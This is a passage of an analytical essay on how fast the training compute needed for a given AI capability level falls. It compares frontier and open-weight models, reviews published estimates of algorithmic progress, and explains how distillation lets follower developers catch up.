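### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 took 6.4 times less compute than GPT-4 and came out 1.8 years later. Spread evenly over that period, the fall is

6.4^(1/1.8) ≈ 2.8

or about 2.8-fold a year. This is a minimum in one respect, because DeepSeek-V3 also scores 7 points higher than GPT-4. DeepSeek could presumably have matched GPT-4 with a smaller run, or done it sooner.

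Comparing GPT-4 with a model closer to its level gives a faster rate. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, was trained with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 125.5 in Epoch's October 2025 edition, about half a point below GPT-4's score in the later edition. The match is only approximate because the scores come from different editions, but it implies that the compute fell sevenfold in 15 months, or almost fivefold a year.

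The rate of 2.8-fold a year also depends on Epoch's estimate of the compute used for GPT-4. The rate would be 1.9-fold if OpenAI used half that much and 4.2-fold if it used twice that much, and none of these three rates is extraordinary.

### From Grok 4 to Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 and took 86 times less compute. It came out 202 days later. The same method of annualising gives

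86^(365/202) ≈ 3,000

so the compute needed for this level of capability apparently fell at a rate of 3,000-fold a year. Nobody should believe this is how fast methods were improving.

Grok 4 is a poor baseline because xAI used far more compute than it needed for that score. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 days after Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 2.6 points higher and, if Epoch's estimates are right, took 7.6 times less compute. Annualising that difference would imply that compute efficiency improves more than 100 billion-fold a year. OpenAI did not make all of that gain in 29 days, because the two companies were already using compute with very different efficiency.

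The short interval then magnifies the difference. Suppose methods across the field improve g-fold a year, and the developer of the later model is also k times more efficient than the developer of the earlier one, for reasons that have nothing to do with time. After t years, the ratio between their compute is

R = k × g^t

and annualising it gives

R^(1/t) = g × k^(1/t)

The true rate is g, and the rest of the estimate is error. If k is 10, the error multiplies the estimated rate by 3.6 when the models are 1.8 years apart, and by 64 when they are 202 days apart. Mistakes in the compute estimates affect the rate in the same way, which is a serious problem because the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

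The next table applies the calculation to several pairs from Epoch's data:

| Earlier model | Later model | Fall in compute | Days apart | Annualised fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.4-fold | 653 | 2.8-fold |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 11-fold | 173 | 170-fold |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 86-fold | 202 | 3,000-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8-fold | 93 | 4,000-fold |
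| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 7.6-fold | 29 | 100 billion-fold |

The falls in compute are all between 6-fold and 86-fold, but the annualised rates differ by a factor of tens of billions, almost entirely because the number of days differs.

A comparison within one company at least partly avoids the problem of k. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 when scaled up. The two models came out a year apart, so this is close to the 2.8-fold gain from the GPT-4 pair. However, the figure is self-reported, and Moonshot attributes it to two changes in the model's architecture, so it may leave out improvements in data and later training.

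### Is the gap really tenfold?

The compute ratios are more useful than the rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 are the closest match, with ECI scores of 142.0 and 142.2. Epoch estimates 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the Claude model (confidence rating "Likely") and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1 ("Confident"), an 8-fold difference. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 differ 11-fold, though K2.5 scores nearly 2 points lower. This limited evidence suggests a roughly tenfold compute gap between matched models.

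This makes the efficiency puzzle harder. The earlier calculation assumed that followers had a tenth of the leaders' compute on the same day. With a six-month lag, a follower matches a model that the leader trained when it had half its current compute. The matched models would then differ fivefold in compute, which implies that efficiency grows 25-fold a year. If they instead differ tenfold, efficiency has to grow 100-fold a year.

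That is hard to believe as a rate of progress, so much of the gap has to come from k. Epoch's data show that developers can differ a great deal at the same time in the compute they use to reach similar scores. xAI's Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 139.2. The original DeepSeek-R1 took 3.5 × 10^24 and scored 139.9. R1 came out four weeks before Grok 3's announcement, so progress over time can't explain why it took a hundredth of the compute. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length before answering, which raises scores with little extra training compute.

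Open-weight developers also differ in how much compute they use to reach similar scores. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released two months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, scored about as high in Epoch's May 2026 data with a fifth of the compute.

Comparing a leader's model with a follower's model that took about the same compute is a more direct test of their methods. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Epoch estimates that it took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and gives it a score of 140.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, in the version released eleven days earlier, took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 145.8. The higher score is only weak evidence that Alibaba's methods were better, because Epoch's uncertainty intervals for the two scores overlap widely, OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away, and Alibaba may have tuned its model harder for public benchmarks.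 Still, the pair is some evidence against the idea that followers need years to learn what leaders know.

Leading developers may also be able to reach higher scores with less compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 137.7. GPT-5, released about five months later, scored 12 points higher with just over a sixth of the compute. The comparison is rough because GPT-5's compute figure is speculative and GPT-5 reasons at length, while GPT-4.5 does not. If it is even approximately right, the compute used in a large training run is a poor indicator of how much a given score requires.

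### What the figure for the final run leaves out

All of these ratios compare the training of released models. A developer has to spend compute on other things before and after that.

*Research compute* goes into experiments and into runs that never become a released model, including failed ones. The 6 × N × D formula counts only the recipe the developer finally chose. If a company tries twenty recipes on small models and abandons one large run halfway through, C includes none of that compute. The formula omits research compute for both leaders and followers, so the ratio could be biased in either direction.

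Followers can probably save much of the compute spent on experiments by reading published work. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several parts of K3 to DeepSeek, including its methods for compressing attention (the operation that lets a model relate each word to the others) and for dividing work among experts. DeepSeek ran the experiments that showed these ideas worked. Moonshot, K3's developer, has in turn published software for its own attention method, so the next developer can skip some of Moonshot's experiments. The small amount of compute a follower uses for training is therefore a poor guide to how much was needed to discover the methods.

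*Reinforcement learning* comes after pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model attempts tasks, and the training program reinforces the attempts that succeed. Applying the formula to pre-training tokens leaves out the compute used for this stage. According to genaiassembling, K3 had nine separate teacher models, covering three fields of work at three levels of reasoning effort, which Moonshot then distilled into one. Across training and evaluation, Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computer environments where the model can practise.

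Epoch's figures include some of this later training, but not consistently. They rise from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 to 3.5 × 10^24 for the original R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, and from 3.0 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 to 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking. For Qwen3-235B, however, Epoch gives 4.8 × 10^24 for both the April and July 2025 versions, although the score rose by 6 points between them. That is about five months of progress at the frontier's rate of 15 points a year. Alibaba must have used some extra compute to achieve this, though part of the rise may also come from letting the July version reason for longer.

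The compute used to train a distilled model's teachers is also missing. Some teachers are the developer's own models, like K3's nine, and others may be a competitor's. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of distilling from 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is true, some of the compute behind Kimi's abilities was Anthropic's, though how much capability such copying can transfer is a separate question.

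### Longer answers in place of more training

*Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer. A developer can often raise a model's score by letting it write more before it gives its final answer, so two models may need very different amounts of inference compute to reach the same score.

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted every token that models wrote, including their reasoning, to answer 200 questions from existing tests. Half the questions were in mathematics and the rest in coding and science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at its maximum setting, answered 82.5% of them correctly and wrote an average of 83,600 tokens per question. GPT-5.4, at its medium setting, answered 82.0% correctly with an average of 3,200 tokens. The open-weight model therefore wrote 26 times as many tokens for about the same accuracy. Kimi K2.6 came within a point of Google's Gemini 3.1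 Pro but wrote 13 times as many tokens.

The choice of questions accounts for part of the gap. Du and colleagues started with a larger pool and kept the questions on which models differed most in the number of tokens they wrote, so ordinary questions would probably show a smaller gap. Closed models can also use many tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 28,600 per question, while Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later, needed only 7,500 for nearly the same accuracy.

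Token counts also don't measure compute directly. Writing one token takes about 2 × N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, because answering needs only the forward pass, which accounts for 2 of the 6 operations per parameter per token in training. OpenAI does not disclose N for GPT-5.4. If it is 26 times that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two models use equal compute per question. Prices hint that GPT-5.4 may use more compute per token, since all 200 answers cost $9.50 from GPT-5.4 and $4.70 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But prices include profit margins, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $12.60 for slightly lower accuracy than GPT-5.4.

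Effort settings also affect the comparison. Du and colleagues matched DeepSeek's maximum effort to OpenAI's medium effort. When they raised GPT-5.5 from medium to the highest setting, its score rose from 86% to 90%, and it still wrote only 13,300 tokens. A leading model can therefore still improve at a higher setting when the follower that matches it is already at its maximum.

Whether the extra tokens are expensive depends on how many questions people ask. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and wrote 87,900 tokens per mathematics question, which comes to

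2 × (49 × 10^9) × 87,900 ≈ 8.6 × 10^15 FLOP

per answer. Its training took as much compute as 1.1 billion such answers. For someone running a benchmark, inference is a rounding error. A service with ten million users who each asked one question like this every day would pass the training cost in under four months.

This gives leaders a reason to train larger models than a benchmark score requires. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the largest model that Du and colleagues tested got 67.5% of the questions right, against 21.5% for a small one, whose answers were 4.4 times as long. A company with many users may be willing to pay for a bigger training run if it makes every later answer shorter. Epoch's index doesn't take answer length into account. Some of the tenfold gap may therefore be compute that leaders used for improvements that the index doesn't measure and that a follower with the same score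 hasn't matched.

### The chips behind the open-weight models

For some of these developers, "existing hardware" has meant fairly small clusters. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules.

With newer chips, an even smaller cluster could handle a similar training run. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 512 of these chips would deliver 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 70 days, nearly as much as Kimi K2 took. The same 512 chips would need about 34 years to supply the compute Epoch estimates for Grok 4.

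It is unclear which chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware found mentions of three chips in the company's technical blog: Nvidia's H200, the cut-down L20 that Nvidia sells in China, and a processor from a vendor that Moonshot does not name. But the blog mentions them when discussing tests of low-level software, which doesn't establish that Moonshot trained K3 on any of them.

The followers have also increased their training compute. DeepSeek used about three times as much for V4-Pro as it had for V3 sixteen months earlier. Moonshot's total doubled between K2 and K2.5, and K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as either. Part of their catching up has come from larger training runs, and that part is not evidence of headroom.

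Moonshot argues that scale matters. According to genaiassembling, the K3 report claims that open-weight developers have advanced quickly in reinforcement learning and inference but have mostly kept their models at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expects that if they keep refining models of that size, their models will converge with one another while the best closed models pull further ahead. Moonshot had an interest in saying this, since it had just built a much larger model. Its belief that it needs more compute is still notable, because it is so often cited as proof that compute matters less.

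Developers can get more out of existing chips by rewriting the low-level programs that run on them so that the same operations finish sooner. In one test, genaiassembling reports, K3 rewrote a program for DeepSeek's attention method and cut its running time by 55%. A whole training run would speed up by less, because that program handles only one operation. But any time saved lets a developer run more operations on the same chips in the same month. This raises C in the formula E = A × C without new hardware, and comparing two models' FLOP cannot reveal the gain.

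## Estimating how fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Comparing single pairs of models gave rates from 2.8-fold to 100 billion-fold a year, so researchers pool many models to get a usable estimate. Some fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date. Others choose a level of capability and track over time the smallest training run that reaches it. Most of their estimates still range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, those two rates would cut the compute needed for a given capability by factors of 27 and 216,000.

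### Fitting an equation to many models

The best-known estimate is about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, who used models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, restates the equation they fitted:

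L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E and A have different meanings here than in the formula for effective compute. E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more data shrinks the third.

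To model algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) each by a productivity factor that grows exponentially with the calendar date. If the factor for data doubles, a developer needs half as many tokens to reach the same loss. Because training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, the reductions in parameters and tokens multiply. For example, a yearly gain of 1.7-fold in each would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 2.9. Ho and colleagues estimated a 2.83-fold gain a year, which halves the required compute every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the whole period at 22,000-fold.

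*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, replaces loss with benchmark scores. It first gives each model a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. It assumes that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, with an S-shaped curve on either side. Epoch's capabilities index works the same way. The paper then assumes that

capability = k × log(C) + b

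where k is how much capability extra compute adds and b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data. Efficiency improves when b rises, and dividing the rise by k converts it into compute.

That division causes much of the uncertainty. Suppose b rises by one unit in a year. If tenfold more compute also adds one unit, the better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute. If it adds only half a unit, they were worth a 100-fold increase, and if it adds two units, they were worth about a threefold increase. Estimating k requires models that share a recipe but differ in size. MIRI's study of catch-up progress notes that the paper had only twelve such models, all from Meta's Llama families. The paper's main estimate is sixfold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and a different regression gives 20-fold.

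### Following the smallest run that reaches a score

Aaron Scher, who wrote the MIRI study, combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for models released between 2023 and 2025. At scores spaced five points apart, he fitted a line to the logarithm of the record-low compute against release date. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in compute at that score. He did not use an equation linking compute to capability.

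The median of these slopes is a 16-fold fall a year. Scher's weighted mean, which gives less weight to scores with few useful models, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the study's title. But each line is based on two to eight models, and the rates at individual scores range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold line starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, which distorts the rate as comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5 did.

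One critic argued that a method with such scattered results could not be reliable, and first blamed the scatter on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer estimate. He also compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. However, some of that gain comes from inference compute, because the newer model reasons at length before it answers.

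The choice of score matters in other fields too. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied this kind of method to image classifiers. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a 2.9-fold efficiency gain per year. For 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of about 250,000-fold per year. Only recent top models could reach 88%, so the faster rate probably reflects a few models released close together.

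Scher's own forecast, taking other evidence into account, was that the compute needed to reach a given score would fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, so the two disagreed much more about the method than about the likely result. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so checking the forecasts would mean scoring new models on the old version.

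Ho and colleagues also followed the smallest runs, in an appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and got a central estimate of tenfold a year. These are the main results, with the ranges for Ho's papers as Epoch AI lists them:

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation fitted to loss | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Equation fitted to benchmark scores | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
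| The same paper, other regression | Equation fitted to benchmark scores | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| The same paper, appendix | Smallest run at each score | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Smallest run at each score | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 |

The last two ranges show the spread between individual results, while the others are confidence intervals.

Another paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), whose first author is also Gundlach, tracks the cost of using a model instead of the compute for training it. It found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Among open models, and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year. This doesn't confirm the similar 2024 estimate, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The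 nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of the fall to distillation from ever better large models.

### Why the estimates differ

The threefold estimate leaves out *post-training*, the training stages after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. This probably explains much of the difference from later studies. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as using about ten times the compute would have. Spread over the two years from 2023 to 2025, a one-off tenfold gain multiplies each year's progress by 3.2, which would raise a threefold annual rate to almost tenfold. The rate would stay that high only if developers kept finding improvements that large.

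The studies mostly leave out the compute used in post-training. If later models use more of it, their compute savings look larger than they are. Scher believes post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in his data, though he names Grok 4 as an exception and companies rarely publish the figures.

Developers have also increasingly trained models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. The Intelligence Index that Scher used included tasks that require operating software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. An old model can therefore score badly on the index for reasons that have little to do with how efficiently its developer used compute. Ho thinks training for benchmarks inflates the estimates somewhat, but not by much, because models carry some of what they learn over to other work.

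Whitfill raises a problem that more data would not solve. The 2024 equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, so it treats all developers as equally efficient at any one time, but DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 showed that they are not. These differences would average out if they were unrelated to the size of training runs. But developers see how well their methods work in small experiments before deciding how much to scale up. If those with weak methods compensate with very large runs, the regression underestimates the benefit of scale and attributes improvements that scale produced to the passage of time.

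Whitfill roughly estimates the error from β, the constant that determines how fast the loss falls with more data. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by β, so a value nine times too low makes progress look nine times too fast. Because this rate is measured on a logarithmic scale, applying the correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years and reduce the yearly gain from 2.8-fold to 1.1-fold.

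Whitfill calls this a first pass. Ho and colleagues attributed their low β to the scale of the models in their data. The estimated rate of progress could also be too low, because the companies with the most data may also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when developers with better methods tended to use less data, and as 16.5% when they tended to use more. Whitfill and two co-authors also estimate progress at threefold a year, with an interval of twofold to 40-fold.

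Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating for his paper. His best guess in 2026, counting all training compute, is a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he warns that his guess might change from one day to the next. He believes the rate is several-fold a year partly because OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, and scores far higher on MMLU, an older broad exam. He calculates that this comparison implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

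An efficiency gain of tenfold a year only partly explains how followers keep up. Over a six-month lag, it cuts the compute needed 3.2-fold, but the matched models in Epoch's data differ about tenfold in compute. Copying, differences between developers and errors in the compute figures would account for the remaining factor of about three. Ho's upper figure of 50-fold a year would shrink that factor to 1.4.

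### Gains that grow with scale

Ho also finds his own number suspicious because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs. They came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year, their efficiency should differ by a factor of about a million.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain of 2012–2023 by estimating how much individual improvements contributed. In the small models they retrained, most individual changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, improved it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts still left the total under 100-fold.

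They argue that the missing gains appear only in large runs. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family's loss. The part of the loss that a better model could remove falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with compute. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match the loss of a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave these figures as 6.3 and 26.

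The two exponents determine how quickly the gap widens. To match a transformer that uses C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067). Dividing by C gives the transformer's advantage:

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives a model 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that both should grow about equally, which means roughly tenfold each in this example. The old rule therefore becomes less efficient the further a developer scales up.

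Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the total gain since the LSTM is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer contributes 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The earlier version extended the curves to 10^23 FLOP and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The result is sensitive to the slopes. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers.

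If the pattern is real, algorithmic efficiency can seem to improve every year even when nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute goes into them. These models become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but they stay exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The entire 63% trend comes from applying one old invention at ever larger scale.

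This doesn't fully refute the 2024 estimate. Almost all leading language models since 2018 have been transformers. If methods had not improved since then, later transformers would do no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, and a good enough dataset would show that. A commenter on Byrnes's essay made this point, but acknowledged that compute and date are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

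*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, uses the earlier version of the paper to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved with fixed compute. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the one-off switch to the transformer.

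The effect may be stronger than the paper suggests. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The gain from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model too weak to succeed even occasionally has nothing to learn from, but nobody has measured how that gain changes with compute.

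*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this view in one line. In the notation used for effective compute, it replaces A × C with

capability = min(A, C) × C

While A is smaller than C, better methods raise capability as in the usual formula. Once A reaches C, capability stays at C² however much methods improve, until someone builds a bigger cluster. The paper presents this as a limiting case, and we cannot tell from the evidence on small LSTMs how close the real world is to it.

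### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of the improvement to them. Millidge observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, yet performs far better. He attributes the difference to the data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that Alibaba had generated for training. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers that wanted experts to write questions and worked answers.

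He admits that his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) did roughly this in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

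The two savings overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but switching both the recipe and the data from their 2019 to their 2025 versions improved efficiency by only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That yearly rate is much slower than any in the table. Patel and Han think many gains don't appear in runs this small, and they used no synthetic data, expert-written data or post-training. The data that helps most on their tests would also differ from the data that helps most on a programming test.

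They also doubt that the 12-fold gain from data would survive in a large run. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected data. A frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same documents dozens of times, which works less well than using a bigger, lower-quality dataset. Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. On the other hand, Patel and Han point out that much of the work on model design was meant to make very large runs possible. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP captures almost none of the benefit of that work.

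Byrnes combines the two accounts. He accepts that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction mattered a lot, and guesses that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 together gave less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He first guessed 3-fold to 5-fold, but raised the figure after commenters listed techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Their paper stops in 2023, before most of those techniques appeared. Byrnes thinks the rest of the efficiency gains come from data and from engineering that makes better use of particular chips. Gains from such engineering are limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

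As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold saving might be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. The split is guesswork, and he says he has never trained a language model. But if the hardware share is right, the other three multiply to 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

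Byrnes also disputes Amodei's guess that efficiency is growing about fourfold a year, and suspects that the estimate counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, sees usage fall to 40% on the larger cluster, and gets back to 60% through clever programming. The company may record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an outsider who assumes the new chips run at the usual 60% has already included that gain in the growth of computing power. Amodei has far better information about frontier training than Byrnes does, and he offered fourfold as a current rate, while the 2020 figure he cites from his own team was 1.68-fold a year.

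### What is left at a fixed amount of compute

These accounts have different consequences for a leader whose training compute is fixed. If most past gains came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, the leader already uses them and has little room to improve. For example, a transformer's advantage over an LSTM at 10^26 FLOP may be immense, but every leading model is already a transformer. On this account, followers can still improve quickly with known methods, which help them more each time they build a larger cluster.

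Forethought adds that the same account makes past progress a poor guide to future progress. Some methods may work only above a certain scale, and researchers have had little time to look for the ones that work at today's largest scales. A leader with fixed compute might therefore find more methods than the historical rate suggests. But these would be new inventions, so they would support only Sutskever's view.

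Better data leaves more room for improvement, because a developer can replace a dataset without adding compute to the training run. Ho thinks data explains recent capability gains at nearly constant training compute better than scale-dependent methods do. But the supply of better data is limited. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and developers can select from it only a limited number of times. Expert-written problems and practice environments cost money and mainly improve the skills they cover. Models can write new training data, but that takes inference compute from the same chips.

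## Separating copied capability from independent progress

A developer that is short of chips can distill a leading company's model, which means training on data that the model generates on someone else's chips. Whether premise 3 holds depends on how much of the followers' progress came from distilling the leaders' models.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance between the two lists is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

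KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p is the teacher's list and q is the student's. In this example the divergence is 0.085, and it would be zero if the two lists were identical. An ordinary document shows only that the next word was Canberra. The teacher's list also shows that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, so the student learns more from each token.

The full loss usually combines this divergence with the ordinary one:

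L = (1 − λ) × CE + λ × T² × KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

CE is the ordinary next-token loss, and λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. T is a "temperature" that flattens both lists of probabilities, so small ones have more influence. The factor T² offsets the weaker adjustments that a high temperature would otherwise cause.

A simpler method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes an answer, and the student learns to predict it token by token, using the same loss as in pre-training. The text can include a *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its final answer. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning or write tasks for it to practise on, neither of which requires the student to imitate the teacher.

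Someone who pays for access to a closed model can collect written answers, grades and tasks, but not the model's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post by Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains that the interfaces don't expose enough information for the original method of distillation. Closed developers also tend to hide reasoning traces. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can see all of its probabilities and reasoning.

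### What distillation saves

Distillation can save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, a 2019 model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took only 3% as much compute as training BERT, according to Epoch AI.

DeepSeek later showed that distillation also works for reasoning. It trained several small open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Alibaba model solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead gave it a long course of reinforcement learning without R1's answers.

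How much a student model gains depends on how much of the teacher's reasoning is in its training data. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the output of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the untuned model scored 0.76%. Training on questions and bare answers raised the score to only 3.43%, while training on reasoning traces from Gemini, Claude or GPT raised it to between 52% and 55%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than full traces.

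The jump on GSM8K probably overstates how much mathematics the student learned. The untuned model scored only 0.76%, which is so low that it may often have failed to put its answers in the expected format. On MATH, which is harder, training on question-and-answer pairs alone raised the student's score from 1% to 11%, and training on traces raised it only to between 12% and 16%.

### Who pays for the teacher

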